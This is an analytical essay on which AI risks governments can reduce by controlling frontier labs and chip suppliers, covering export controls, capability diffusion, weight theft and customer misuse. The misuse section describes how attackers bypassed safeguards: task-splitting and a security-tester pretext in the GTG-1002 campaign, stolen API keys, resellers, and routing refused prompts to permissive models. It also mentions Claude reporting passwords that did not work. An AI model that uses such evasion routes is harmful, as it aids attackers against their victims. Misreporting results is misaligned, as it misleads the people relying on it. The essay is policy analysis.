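# Which AI risks can be reduced by controlling a few laboratories and chip suppliers

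## The few companies that can be controlled, and the risks at stake

Concentrated-actor governance applies rules, agreements or supply restrictions to the few companies that build frontier AI or make the chips for it. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, train AI models at or near the highest capability of the day. They all need enormous amounts of compute, the computing power that trains and runs AI models. The chips that provide it come from a supply chain with several chokepoints, which are stages of production that nearly everyone depends on and few suppliers can perform.

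A government has little hope of regulating all the world's programmers, but it can at least identify and contact a dozen very visible companies. This makes AI look unusually easy to govern, but controlling a company only helps with dangers in which the company has some part. Even if every frontier developer fully obeyed a regulator, some dangers would stay as large as before, because the harm comes from elsewhere or because nobody knows what to order. The question is therefore which AI dangers governments can reduce by controlling a few firms.

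### From lithography machines to frontier models

Chipmakers print circuits onto silicon with light, a process called lithography. The smallest feature a machine can print is CD = k₁ × λ / NA, where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how well the optics gather and focus it, and k₁ depends on the rest of the process. Shorter wavelengths therefore allow smaller transistors. Older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use light of 193 nanometres or more, while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use light of 13.5 nanometres. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only manufacturer of EUV machines, according to its *Strategic report* for 2025. Tom's Hardware's *ASML's roadmap for chipmaking lithography tools examined* reports that ASML shipped 48 of them that year, few enough for an export authority to track each one.

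ASML does not seem close to facing a rival in EUV machines. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) reports that the Chinese startup Langdao Silex has shown a prototype EUV light source and promises to commercialise it in three to five years. The prototype's reported performance falls far short of what a factory needs, and a light source is only one component of the machine. Experts doubt that China will have a viable EUV machine within a decade.

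Older equipment weakens this control. A factory can make chips of the 7-nanometre generation on immersion DUV machines (the most precise DUV type) by exposing the same layer several times, though this takes more wafers, time and money. A Russian news report, *Китайские чипмейкеры накопили 343 иммерсионных DUV-сканера* (2026), cites a count by CTS, a Washington research centre, that Chinese chipmakers hold 343 of ASML's immersion machines. Of these, 270 are a model that the 2023 Dutch export restrictions did not cover and that went to China without a licence until September 2024. China took roughly 70% of ASML's immersion sales in both 2024 and 2025. The EUV monopoly therefore lets the Dutch and American governments decide who can make the best AI chips cheaply, but not who can make usable ones.

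The next stage is fabrication, where the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures chips that other firms design. TSMC earned 72.5% of contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, compared with 5.9% for Samsung and 5.4% for China's SMIC, according to TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026). That market includes display drivers and power controllers, so TSMC's share of AI chip manufacturing is probably higher. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) puts TSMC's share of the contract market for the more advanced production processes at about 90% in 2020, with Samsung making the rest. Intel and Samsung brought 2-nanometre devices to market in early 2026, ahead of TSMC, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026). But those devices are processors for laptops and phones,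 and TrendForce reports that AI server chips are keeping TSMC's 5/4- and 3-nanometre lines fully booked.

Chip design is less concentrated than it was. Analysts compare chips in H100-equivalents. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research institute Epoch AI, calculates these by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by those of Nvidia's H100, then multiplying by the number of chips. On this measure, Voronoi, a data-graphics site, credits Nvidia with 65.5% of the AI compute that the main designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025. Google came second with 976,000 H100-equivalents to Nvidia's 2.96 million, and AMD, Amazon and Huawei were far behind. A government that controlled only Nvidia would miss about a third of the supply. This competition matters less for governance than it seems to, because Google, AMD and Amazon, like Nvidia, have their chips made at TSMC.

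Most of the finished chips go to cloud companies. By Epoch AI's estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google held the most, mainly in chips of its own design. Lennart Heim, a researcher on compute policy, argued for using cloud providers as a point of control in an interview with Rob Wiblin, *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era*. A provider can cut off a customer at any moment, whereas a government has much more trouble reaching a chip that has left the country. However, because customers expect confidentiality, the provider can see little more than roughly how many chips they rented and for how many hours.

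The developers are at the end of the supply chain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five of them used at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents: about 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, just under 1 million for Meta's laboratory and 615,000 for SpaceXAI. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so a rule on cloud providers would also affect them. Such a rule would work less well on Google DeepMind, because its parent company owns the data centres and would have to report on itself.

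All five are American. American regulators can't directly control Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and can affect them mainly through their supply of chips. The leading laboratories also account for less than half of AI compute, according to a tentative estimate by Epoch AI. Rules for developers and rules for chips therefore apply to different sets of organizations, and a proposal that mentions only "the AI companies" may be about either kind of rule.

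### What makes compute governable

Chips get so much attention because the other ingredients of AI are hard to control. Training data, algorithms and finished models are information, and anyone who has a copy can make another. Sastry and colleagues name four properties that set compute apart.

Large AI data centres are detectable. One with 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts and needs permits, cooling and a grid connection. The scale has since grown a great deal, and OpenAI's whole fleet reached about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Knowing what runs inside a data centre is harder than finding it, since many host AI work alongside other computing.

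Compute is excludable because whoever has the chips can keep others from using them, and two users cannot use the same chip capacity at the same time. Sastry and colleagues contrast this with the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm. Compute is also quantifiable, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and bandwidth. Outsiders can only estimate the count roughly. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Google DeepMind runs from 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents, so enforcing a treaty or law that depends on exact numbers would require access to company records. Finally, the supply chain is concentrated, as described above, and barriers to entry are so high that new suppliers take years to appear.

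The longer paper argues that these properties give a government three capacities. Visibility is the ability to know who is developing and using advanced AI. A state could get it by making cloud providers report very large training jobs, or through an international registry of chips. Allocation is the ability to influence which systems get built, when and by whom, for example by subsidising computing for defensive research or denying chips to a rival. Enforcement is the ability to respond when somebody breaks a rule, and the proposals for it are more speculative. One is a chip that can connect at high speed to only a limited number of other chips, so that nobody could build a large training cluster from such chips. Heim, Anderljung and colleagues conceded in *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of the longer paper, that such chips did not exist. Another proposal is a cryptographic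 lock on large training runs that opens only when several parties agree.

Sastry and colleagues expect any regime to include rules on how people use AI, but they give two reasons why these rules would not be enough for the worst cases. First, a regulator cannot find every copy of a model, since one copy runs on relatively little hardware and thieves can take even a model that its developer never released. Second, a single use can have disproportionately large effects, as when a model helps somebody design a pathogen and the design then circulates. Some of the danger also arises during internal deployment, when a developer uses its own model inside the company, where rules for products on the market may not apply.

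The case that control is feasible is strong, but Heim and colleagues add that feasible control can be ineffective or harmful. They also call it healthy to suspect their paper of favouring AI developers, since several of its authors were OpenAI employees. Two of the objections they raise recur in this debate: the compute needed for any given capability keeps falling, and controls on compute give power to whoever runs them.

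### What authorities can already require

As of October 2026, the European Commission has the broadest powers, having been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since August. It can demand documents, evaluate a model, order its provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model from the European market, and fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. The heavier duties, including risk assessment and incident reporting, apply by default to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a threshold the law can use because compute is measurable.

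In the United States, the rules for developers come mostly from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois also has a measure for frontier developers, SB 315.

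The US Commerce Department requires export licences for sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and the Netherlands restricts exports of lithography equipment. Researchers at CTS want a complete ban on exports of immersion DUV machines to China and limits on spare parts and servicing for the machines already in China's advanced factories. *Китайские чипмейкеры накопили 343 иммерсионных DUV-сканера* describes this proposal as consistent with the MATCH Act, a bipartisan bill that reached Congress in April 2026.

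Most of the powers that governments have over developers provide information. Neither the EU act nor California's law requires a company to get a licence before training a model or limits how fast it may proceed. In Sastry and colleagues' terms, these laws add a good deal of visibility and some enforcement, while export controls are a crude form of allocation. Arguments for "controlling the laboratories" therefore usually depend on powers that governments would still have to create.

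### The harms, and why racing is not one of them

In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) sort AI risks by cause, which is useful here because whoever controls the companies acts on causes. Misuse occurs when people deliberately use an AI system to cause harm, such as when a criminal group has a model write malware. The system may work exactly as its makers designed it. Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues aims or uses means that its developers did not intend, which can happen even when everyone involved meant well. Power concentration occurs when a small group, which could be a company, a government or a faction inside either, gains control over others that existing institutions cannot check. Grey and Segerie class it as a systemic risk, one that arises from how AI becomes part of a society and does not require any single malfunction.

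Another risk worth adding is frontier accidents, meaning unintended harm from training, testing or using a leading model, including before its release. Accidents can do damage directly, although Grey and Segerie treat them as something that makes the other risks worse. If engineers misconfigure a test and a model attacks a real company's servers instead of simulated ones, that company is harmed whatever the model's aims were. Accidents overlap with misalignment, since unintended behaviour by the model may be part of the cause. Keeping the two categories separate is still useful in practice, because better containment might have prevented the damage even if nobody could have corrected the model.

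Racing is competition that leads developers or states to give up safety for speed. Here Grey and Segerie's label of "risk amplifier" seems right. Suppose a company skips two months of testing because a competitor is about to launch, and a customer then uses the untested model to break into a hospital network. The harm is the break-in. Counting the race as a further harm would count the same damage twice. In symbols, if hᵢ is the size of each harm and pᵢ its probability, the expected total is

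Σ pᵢ(r) × hᵢ

where r stands for the intensity of the race. Racing has no term of its own and enters only by changing the probabilities. (The sum is bookkeeping, and it assumes that each event goes under one heading only.) Proliferation, the spread of a given AI capability to more actors, enters in the same way.

An agreement that slows the race has achieved nothing yet if developers spend the extra months on something other than safety. Its value depends on how much it reduces the probabilities of misuse, misalignment, accidents and power grabs, and it may greatly reduce one of these while barely changing another.

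### Three questions to put to each risk

For any of these risks, whether control of a few firms would help comes down to three things:

1. Does the route to harm pass through a controlled firm?
2. Can the controller change what that firm does?
3. Is there a known safe course to require?

The policy fails if the answer to any of these questions is no. For example, the harm may not involve the large firms at all. Heim and colleagues cite AlphaFold 2, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of the compute used for models like GPT-4. A dangerous specialised model of that size would fall below any compute threshold set for frontier developers, and a threshold low enough to cover it would also cover many harmless models.

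To change a firm's conduct, a government needs jurisdiction, information and a penalty large enough to affect the firm's decisions. A state legislature has some power over a company with offices and customers in the state, but almost none over a developer abroad. The government must also be willing to use its power, and it may not be if it sees the firm as a national asset.

Proposals give the least attention to whether a safe course exists. A regulator can always order a company to stop, and sometimes that may be right, but stopping is so expensive that few governments will order it or keep the order in place for long. The outcome therefore usually depends on whether anyone knows how to proceed without causing the harm. Engineers mostly know how to do this with bridges and aircraft, and the regulator's job is to make firms follow the known methods. Without such knowledge, a rule can require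 a company to write a plan but can't ensure that the plan works.

Controlling a few laboratories should reduce the risk of model theft a good deal. A criminal group might steal the weights of a frontier model (the trained parameters, which amount to the model itself) to run it without the developer's safeguards. The weights sit on computers that the developer owns or rents, so a government can probably make theft harder by demanding security standards, sending inspectors and fining a company that falls short. Some of the necessary precautions are already known, since banks and defence contractors limit who can copy sensitive files and watch for large transfers out of the network. These measures would stop most criminals but perhaps not a determined intelligence service, so the remaining risk would come mostly from hostile states.

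If the developer instead publishes the weights for anyone to download, the group no longer has to steal them. A regulator that steps in a week later can still fine the company and require excellent security, but the company cannot retrieve the copies already on other people's machines.

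## Slowing the spread of dangerous AI capabilities

As long as a developer keeps a model's weights private, others who want its capabilities have to train their own model, learn from the private model's answers, or steal the weights. Governments can make all of this harder. Chip restrictions limit who can carry out large training runs, and security rules limit who can copy the results. These measures only delay the spread of a capability, and the length of the delay depends on how quickly the capability gets cheaper.

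### A fixed capability gets cheaper while the frontier gets dearer

Matching a fixed AI capability gets cheaper every year, while reaching the frontier, meaning the best that anyone can do at the time, gets more expensive. OpenAI spent at least $4.6 million on compute to train GPT-3 in 2020. Two years later, a company called Mosaic claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. GPT-4, meanwhile, reportedly cost as much as $100 million in 2023.

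Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, collect these figures and explain how the two trends fit together. If a developer invests i dollars in training compute, the performance p of the resulting model is

p = f_a(f_h(i))

where f_h gives the number of operations that the money buys and f_a gives the performance that the developer gets from those operations. Chips improve and so do training methods, so both functions rise over time. For a fixed p, the necessary investment falls, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For a fixed i, performance rises, which they call the performance effect. The same gain in efficiency lets newcomers in and moves the leaders forward.

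Suppose a dangerous skill appears once a model passes a certain level of performance. A company with an enormous budget reaches that level first. After a few efficiency gains, a mid-sized company can train a model with the skill, and eventually a hobbyist can. The large company is far ahead by then, but the hobbyist's model still has the dangerous skill. Dangerous capabilities therefore tend to appear first in a few firms that a government can reach, then spread beyond them. Pilz and colleagues call the interval before they spread the critical period.

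The basic model assumes that budgets stay constant and that every developer benefits equally from new methods. In practice, leading developers have raised their spending much faster than others and have stopped publishing their best methods, which lengthens their lead. The lead is shorter for tasks where better performance stops being useful beyond some level. Software has read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a more accurate system gives its owner almost no advantage. Some kinds of attack may have a similar limit, because an attacker whose model can already write malware that gets past a hospital's defences has little use for a better model.

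Chip restrictions affect f_h by making computing operations scarcer and more expensive for anyone who cannot buy the best hardware. Secrecy about training methods affects f_a. The equation does not apply to someone who downloads or steals finished weights, because they pay only to run the model.

### How fast the price falls

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 38 benchmarks into one scale and placed 179 models on it. They then assumed that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as

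C = k log F + b

where k is the gain from extra compute and b is the quality of the training methods. To find k, they compared models of different sizes that a developer had trained with the same recipe. They got k = 0.168, and found b rising by 0.297 a year among the most capable models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore falls by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

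This number is less certain than the formula makes it look. Only three model families, all versions of Meta's Llama, had enough data to estimate k, and the range runs from no fall to a 50-fold fall each year. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best training methods instead of the most capable ones, their central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic AI risk, used a different method and got higher figures. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the smallest amount of training compute that any model had used so far to reach each of a series of scores on a public index of model capability. The median result is a 16-fold fall each year, and a weighted average gives about 60-fold. The post's author expected about 20-fold for the following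 year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200. An older estimate, which covered 2012 to 2023 and left out the later stages of training, was only 3-fold a year.

MIRI's method probably overstates the fall somewhat. Developers increasingly tune their models to the benchmarks, and newer "reasoning" models do more of their computing during use, so training compute no longer captures all the computing they need. But what matters for proliferation is how soon others can catch up by any means, including imitation, and MIRI is measuring that.

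If the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls r-fold a year, it takes ln 100 / ln r years to fall 100-fold. By the same arithmetic, a chip restriction that leaves a developer with a tenth of the compute it would otherwise have delays its reaching that capability by ln 10 / ln r years, provided that the developer benefits from new methods as fast as everyone else.

| Yearly fall in compute for a fixed capability | Time for a 100-fold fall | Delay from a tenfold cut in compute |
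|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years | 7 months |

The middle column lists estimates of how long it would take for a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today to need only 10²⁴. MIRI's 80% interval for that period runs from under 11 months to more than six and a half years, so laws should not rely on a single row.

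Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-5, released in August 2025, with 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot released less than six months later, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly an eleventh as much. On Epoch AI's index of overall capability, GPT-5 scores 150.0 and Kimi K2.5 scores 148.2, a difference well within the margin of error. The compute figure for GPT-5 is speculative, so the true ratio could be quite different. But if the estimates are roughly right, Kimi K2.5 falls below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations while performing about as well as a model far above it. If regulators leave a threshold fixed, it will miss more and more dangerous models, but if they keep lowering it, it will eventually cover small companies and universities.

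The causes of the fall matter as well as its speed. Epoch AI suggests that most of the progress may come from better training data rather than better algorithms, but warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change the estimates by close to a factor of ten. Data is easy to copy, and a leading model can generate more of it, so restricting chips does little to stop this kind of progress. However, a review by a University of Chicago team, also published by Epoch AI, found that the largest algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. A country short of chips may therefore be better at copying methods than inventing them. If so, chip restrictions would slow its work at the frontier much more than its efforts to match capabilities that others already have.

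### How far behind open-weight models are

The lag between closed and open-weight models is the most visible measure of how quickly capabilities reach the public. Researchers take the best open model, find when a closed model first scored as well, and count the months between the two releases. Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed by four months on average since January. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, compared the length of the tasks that models can complete and found a lag of 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. The newest count, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), puts Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind in December 2026 and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

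Hacking ability is more relevant to harm than a general index of AI capability. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers two Chinese open-weight models. On 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, GLM-5.2 matched the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older that was not at the frontier even when new.

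AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so it describes the gap as narrowing. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, reports a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on Epoch AI's cyber index. The two organizations use different tests, but this result is a reason not to assume that the gap will keep narrowing.

The estimated lag depends heavily on the test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates models, agrees with AISI that GLM-5.2's hacking skills were about four months behind. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) places its overall capability level with that of a model six months older. On a software test that CAISI had kept private, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the closed model it had matched on hacking, even though its developer claimed it was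 better than that model's successor. Private tests are probably the better guide, because developers can't tune a model to questions they have never seen.

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows that a model's average performance can hide what it sometimes achieves. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never turned a flaw into full control of the program, whereas the leading closed models did so for about 20. On a simulated company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. At that rate, an attacker who can retry would need about 22 attempts for a 90% chance of success, if the attempts are independent. Real networks are harder to attack than the simulation,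 which had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

Most people who download Kimi K3's weights can't run the model themselves, because the files take up about 1.56 terabytes and the setup that Mozilla lists for running it has 64 or more AI chips. They can instead rent the hardware or use a hosting company, often cheaply. AISI estimated that a long run on its simulated network costs about $85 with Anthropic's closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Prices for a fixed level of performance have also dropped quickly. According to Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, Mozilla found that the price of GPT-4-level output fell from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens (fragments of text) in three years.

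The open-weight lag partly reflects the leaders' advantage in money and skill, and much of it exists because the leading companies choose not to publish their models' weights, so government control can't account for all of it. If one of these companies released the weights of its best model, the lag would drop to zero. If Chinese companies stopped publishing theirs, the lag would grow, even though those companies would be no further behind. The lag therefore measures how far behind the frontier an ordinary criminal's models are, and a foreign state may be closer.

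### How chips and computing get past the restrictions

The most direct way around an export restriction is smuggling. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. If each chip was about as fast as an H100, the median estimate is nearly a quarter of the computing power SpaceXAI used at the end of 2025. That would be plenty for a serious developer, but smugglers presumably sell the chips to many buyers.

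Enforcement has caught only a small part of this smuggling. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. At around $30,000 a chip, that is a little over 5,000 chips, or about 4% of the median estimate for a single year. Prosecutions still raise the price of smuggled chips and make supply unreliable, which matters to a company planning a cluster of tens of thousands of chips.

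The largest known failure of chip export controls occurred at TSMC, the chokepoint itself. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reported in *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025) that TSMC had made more than 2 million processor dies for Huawei, which ordered them through other companies. Huawei's leading AI chip at the time used two dies, so these could supply up to a million chips, several times the median estimate for smuggling. Because buyers can order through other companies in this way, a single manufacturer is easy to regulate only if it knows who its customers are.

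A company can also leave the chips abroad and use them over the internet. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai company, had arranged to use about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. This required no smuggling, because export rules had been written for shipments of hardware, not rentals. The cluster is tiny compared with those of the frontier developers, and there is no good public total for such arrangements. Regulators can still restrict the use of rented chips, unlike smuggled ones, because the cloud provider can cut the customer off.

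China's own chip production is a slower-growing gap in export controls than others, but potentially a much larger one. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. Even if each were as good as an H100, they would provide less than an eighth of the computing power OpenAI alone was using by the end of the year. Kessler had an interest in showing that the controls worked, and output has probably grown since. Chinese factories also already have hundreds of immersion lithography machines, so this supply will not disappear, whatever exporters do next.

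Finally, a developer might spread a training run over many small sites to avoid notice. A large data centre's power demand reveals it, but a site with 2,000 H100s draws only about as much power as a large factory and attracts much less attention. Spreading out a run is difficult because chips must constantly exchange results during training, and links between sites are far slower than links within a building. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimated that the largest training runs of this kind used roughly a thousandth of the compute of frontier runs. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls 6-fold each year, runs of that size could match today's frontier capability in just under four years. A state with its own fibre-optic cables between sites could do much better than volunteers on the public internet, so this estimate is a poor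 guide to what a determined government could hide.

All of these leaks are easier to use for catching up than for leading. A few thousand chips can be enough to train or run a model at last year's level, but a developer that wants to lead needs hundreds of thousands, with reliable power and spare parts. Chip restrictions therefore probably do most to keep a rival state from building the most advanced models, and do little to keep smaller groups from getting older capabilities.

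### Copying a model instead of training one

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, does not require access to the other model's weights. A developer sends a leading model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This transfers some of the results of expensive training for the price of the queries.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Anthropic (2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic competes with these developers, and its allegations don't show how much the exchanges improved their models. At a few thousand tokens each, the exchanges would amount to tens of billions of tokens, far fewer than the trillions that developers use in the first stage of training. But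 worked solutions to difficult problems are much more valuable than ordinary web pages, and developers can use them in the later stages of training that turn a general model into a capable assistant.

Distillation may copy some skills better than others. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why Kimi K3 does so much worse than the American models on cyber exploits. That would make sense if the American models refuse to answer the most dangerous questions, because a student model can't learn from answers its teacher never gives. If this explanation is right, the safeguards developers built to stop customers from misusing their models also slow the spread of the most dangerous skills.

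A government can require developers to verify customers, limit the number of queries and share information about suspicious accounts. These measures can make it harder for competitors to learn from a model's outputs, but they can't prevent it completely, because developers earn money by selling those outputs. A developer can prevent it only by keeping the model inside the company.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once. There is little public evidence of how common such theft is, partly because thieves and victims both have reasons to keep quiet, so a lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it is rare. Researchers can still assess how exposed the weights are. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., 2024), a study from the research organization RAND, lists 38 distinct ways to attack them, from bribing employees to tampering with hardware. It also describes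 five levels of security, the highest of which should withstand the best-funded operations of the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues thought reaching this level would probably require help from national security agencies.

Because large models take longer to copy, a developer can slow theft simply by limiting how fast data leaves the computers that hold the weights. At a gigabit per second, a thief could copy a model as large as Kimi K3 in about three and a half hours. At one megabit per second, the same theft would take 144 days, giving the developer much more time to detect it. Such a strict limit would be awkward for a company that serves millions of customers from the same machines, but much easier to impose on a model it has not yet released.

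### What a few months are worth

AISI describes the lag between closed and open models as time for defenders to prepare. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had measured. If the lag AISI measured, four to seven months, held for these jumps, an open model with similar skills would appear between August and November 2026. AISI cautions that the lag doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps, and the open model Kimi K3 was still well short of the two closed models in July. Whether or not open models catch up on that schedule, it is sensible for somebody who runs a hospital network to prepare for attackers with these skills.

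Delaying attackers' access to a dangerous capability does little by itself to reduce the damage. Suppose that a new hacking capability causes 10 units of damage a month until its targets are repaired and 1 unit a month afterwards, and that repairs take five months. If attackers and defenders get the capability on the same day, the damage over five years is 5 × 10 + 55 × 1 = 105 units. If defenders get it five months earlier but do nothing until the attackers have it too, the damage is 5 × 10 + 50 × 1 = 100 units, about 5% less. If they use those five months to finish the repairs, the damage is 55 × 1 = 55 units, a little over half of the original total. The numbers are invented, but the result holds whenever the damage is concentrated in the period before repairs.

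Defenders can use the lead only if someone discovers the dangerous capability early. Pilz and colleagues point out that a developer may not notice everything its model can do until the public has it, when part of the critical period has already passed. Governments can require tests before release and require developers to report the results. The tests are most useful if they begin during internal deployment. Researchers measure the lag between release dates, so a developer that finds a dangerous skill two months before release, and tells the right people, gives defenders two months more than the measured lag.

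The developer then has to give defenders access to the model, including the people who maintain widely used software, many of whom are volunteers who can't pay for a frontier model. With access, they can search their own code for the flaws that attackers will be able to find a few months later. Because of the performance effect, the leaders will usually have a better model than the attackers. Even where performance has reached a ceiling, the leaders can run many more copies than attackers can. Pilz and colleagues expect that companies may not build such defences unprompted, so governments may have to pay for them.

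Most of the time needed to fix a software flaw comes after someone has found it. The discoverer has to tell the software's maker, the maker has to write and test a correction, and then thousands of organizations have to install it. If finding the flaws takes one month, corrections take two and installation takes four, a five-month lead leaves many targets exposed for the last two months. A faster model shortens the search, but a hospital still needs enough technicians to install the corrections. Money for installing updates and replacing old equipment could therefore reduce harm more than another month of delay at the frontier.

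These measures work less well where attack is much easier than defence. Pilz and colleagues give the example of an AI system that designs toxic agents, where even a better system may not find a cure in time. Governments then have to use the months of delay to introduce controls on physical materials, such as checks on orders for synthetic DNA and on laboratory equipment, which work no matter which model the attacker used. If these checks are not in place when the capability spreads, governments will have delayed the danger by a few months but not reduced it.

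## Preventing misuse by customers and outsiders

An attacker may not have to wait for dangerous AI capabilities to spread, because the easiest way to get an AI system's help is to open an account with a frontier developer and ask. The model is hosted, meaning it runs on computers the provider controls, and the user only sends requests and receives answers. If the provider refuses, the attacker can download an open-weight model or, for some purposes, look for a small specialised model. Governments have far more influence over hosted models than over these alternatives, so the value of regulating providers depends on how useful the alternatives are to attackers.

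### What a provider can do about its customers

Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's systems, which gives the provider several chances to stop misuse. The provider trains the model to refuse harmful requests. It also runs classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block the ones that look dangerous. It can verify customers' identities, monitor accounts over several weeks and ban those being misused. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It is hard to judge from that number how well the system works, because nobody knows how many attackers Anthropic missed.

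Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes GTG-1002, a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group used Claude against about 30 organizations and broke into a handful of them. According to Anthropic, Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The operators told Claude that they worked for security firms testing their clients' defences, and they divided the campaign into small tasks that each looked legitimate on their own.

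Anthropic detected the sustained activity in mid-September 2025. It spent ten days working out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it found them, notified victims and the authorities, and later improved its classifiers. This came too late for the organizations that the group had already broken into. But if the group had run its own model, no provider would have been watching, and the victims would have had to notice the attack themselves. Claude's exaggerated results also hindered the attackers. For example, it reported finding passwords that did not work. This was a weakness of the model, not a safeguard, so defenders shouldn't rely on it in newer models.

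Anthropic is the only source for most of this and benefits from looking vigilant. But if its account is right, a rule that only required models to refuse harmful requests would have done little against GTG-1002, because the individual requests seemed harmless. A rule requiring providers to monitor for patterns across conversations and accounts would have been more useful.

### How banned users get back in

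Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several ways that misusers get around bans, with cases from December 2025 to August 2026. One politically motivated hacker ran a month-long campaign against European parties and media organizations using only stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a model. Identity checks don't help much against stolen keys, because the account belongs to an honest customer. Other users bought access from resellers, who sent many people's requests through accounts with false identities.

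Banned users also keep what a model has already produced for them. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that was using Claude to write software for guided weapons, but the group had already built a simulation tool that worked without Claude.

In May 2026 Anthropic's biological classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have made a virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. The request came through a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not sell its services. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days. The platform's developer also built a fallback that used more permissive models for prompts Claude would refuse. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm, but the fallback would work equally well for someone who did.

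Cases like this are a good argument for government rules. When one company becomes stricter, some of its worst customers move to a competitor, so the company loses business and the public benefits less. A minimum standard for all large providers would prevent the easiest of these moves. It could also require providers to warn each other about banned users, which Anthropic says it already does voluntarily in some cases.

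Safeguards can limit how much help misusers get from a model even when they don't block access completely. One researcher spent several weeks in conversations with Claude planning experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals. The classifiers on Anthropic's better models blocked this subject, so the researcher had to use two of its weakest. Anthropic estimates that most of the help was clerical. Only one of the misuse cases Anthropic describes, a case of distillation, involved its most capable models, the Fable and Mythos classes. This is encouraging, but Anthropic is least likely to find the most careful misusers.

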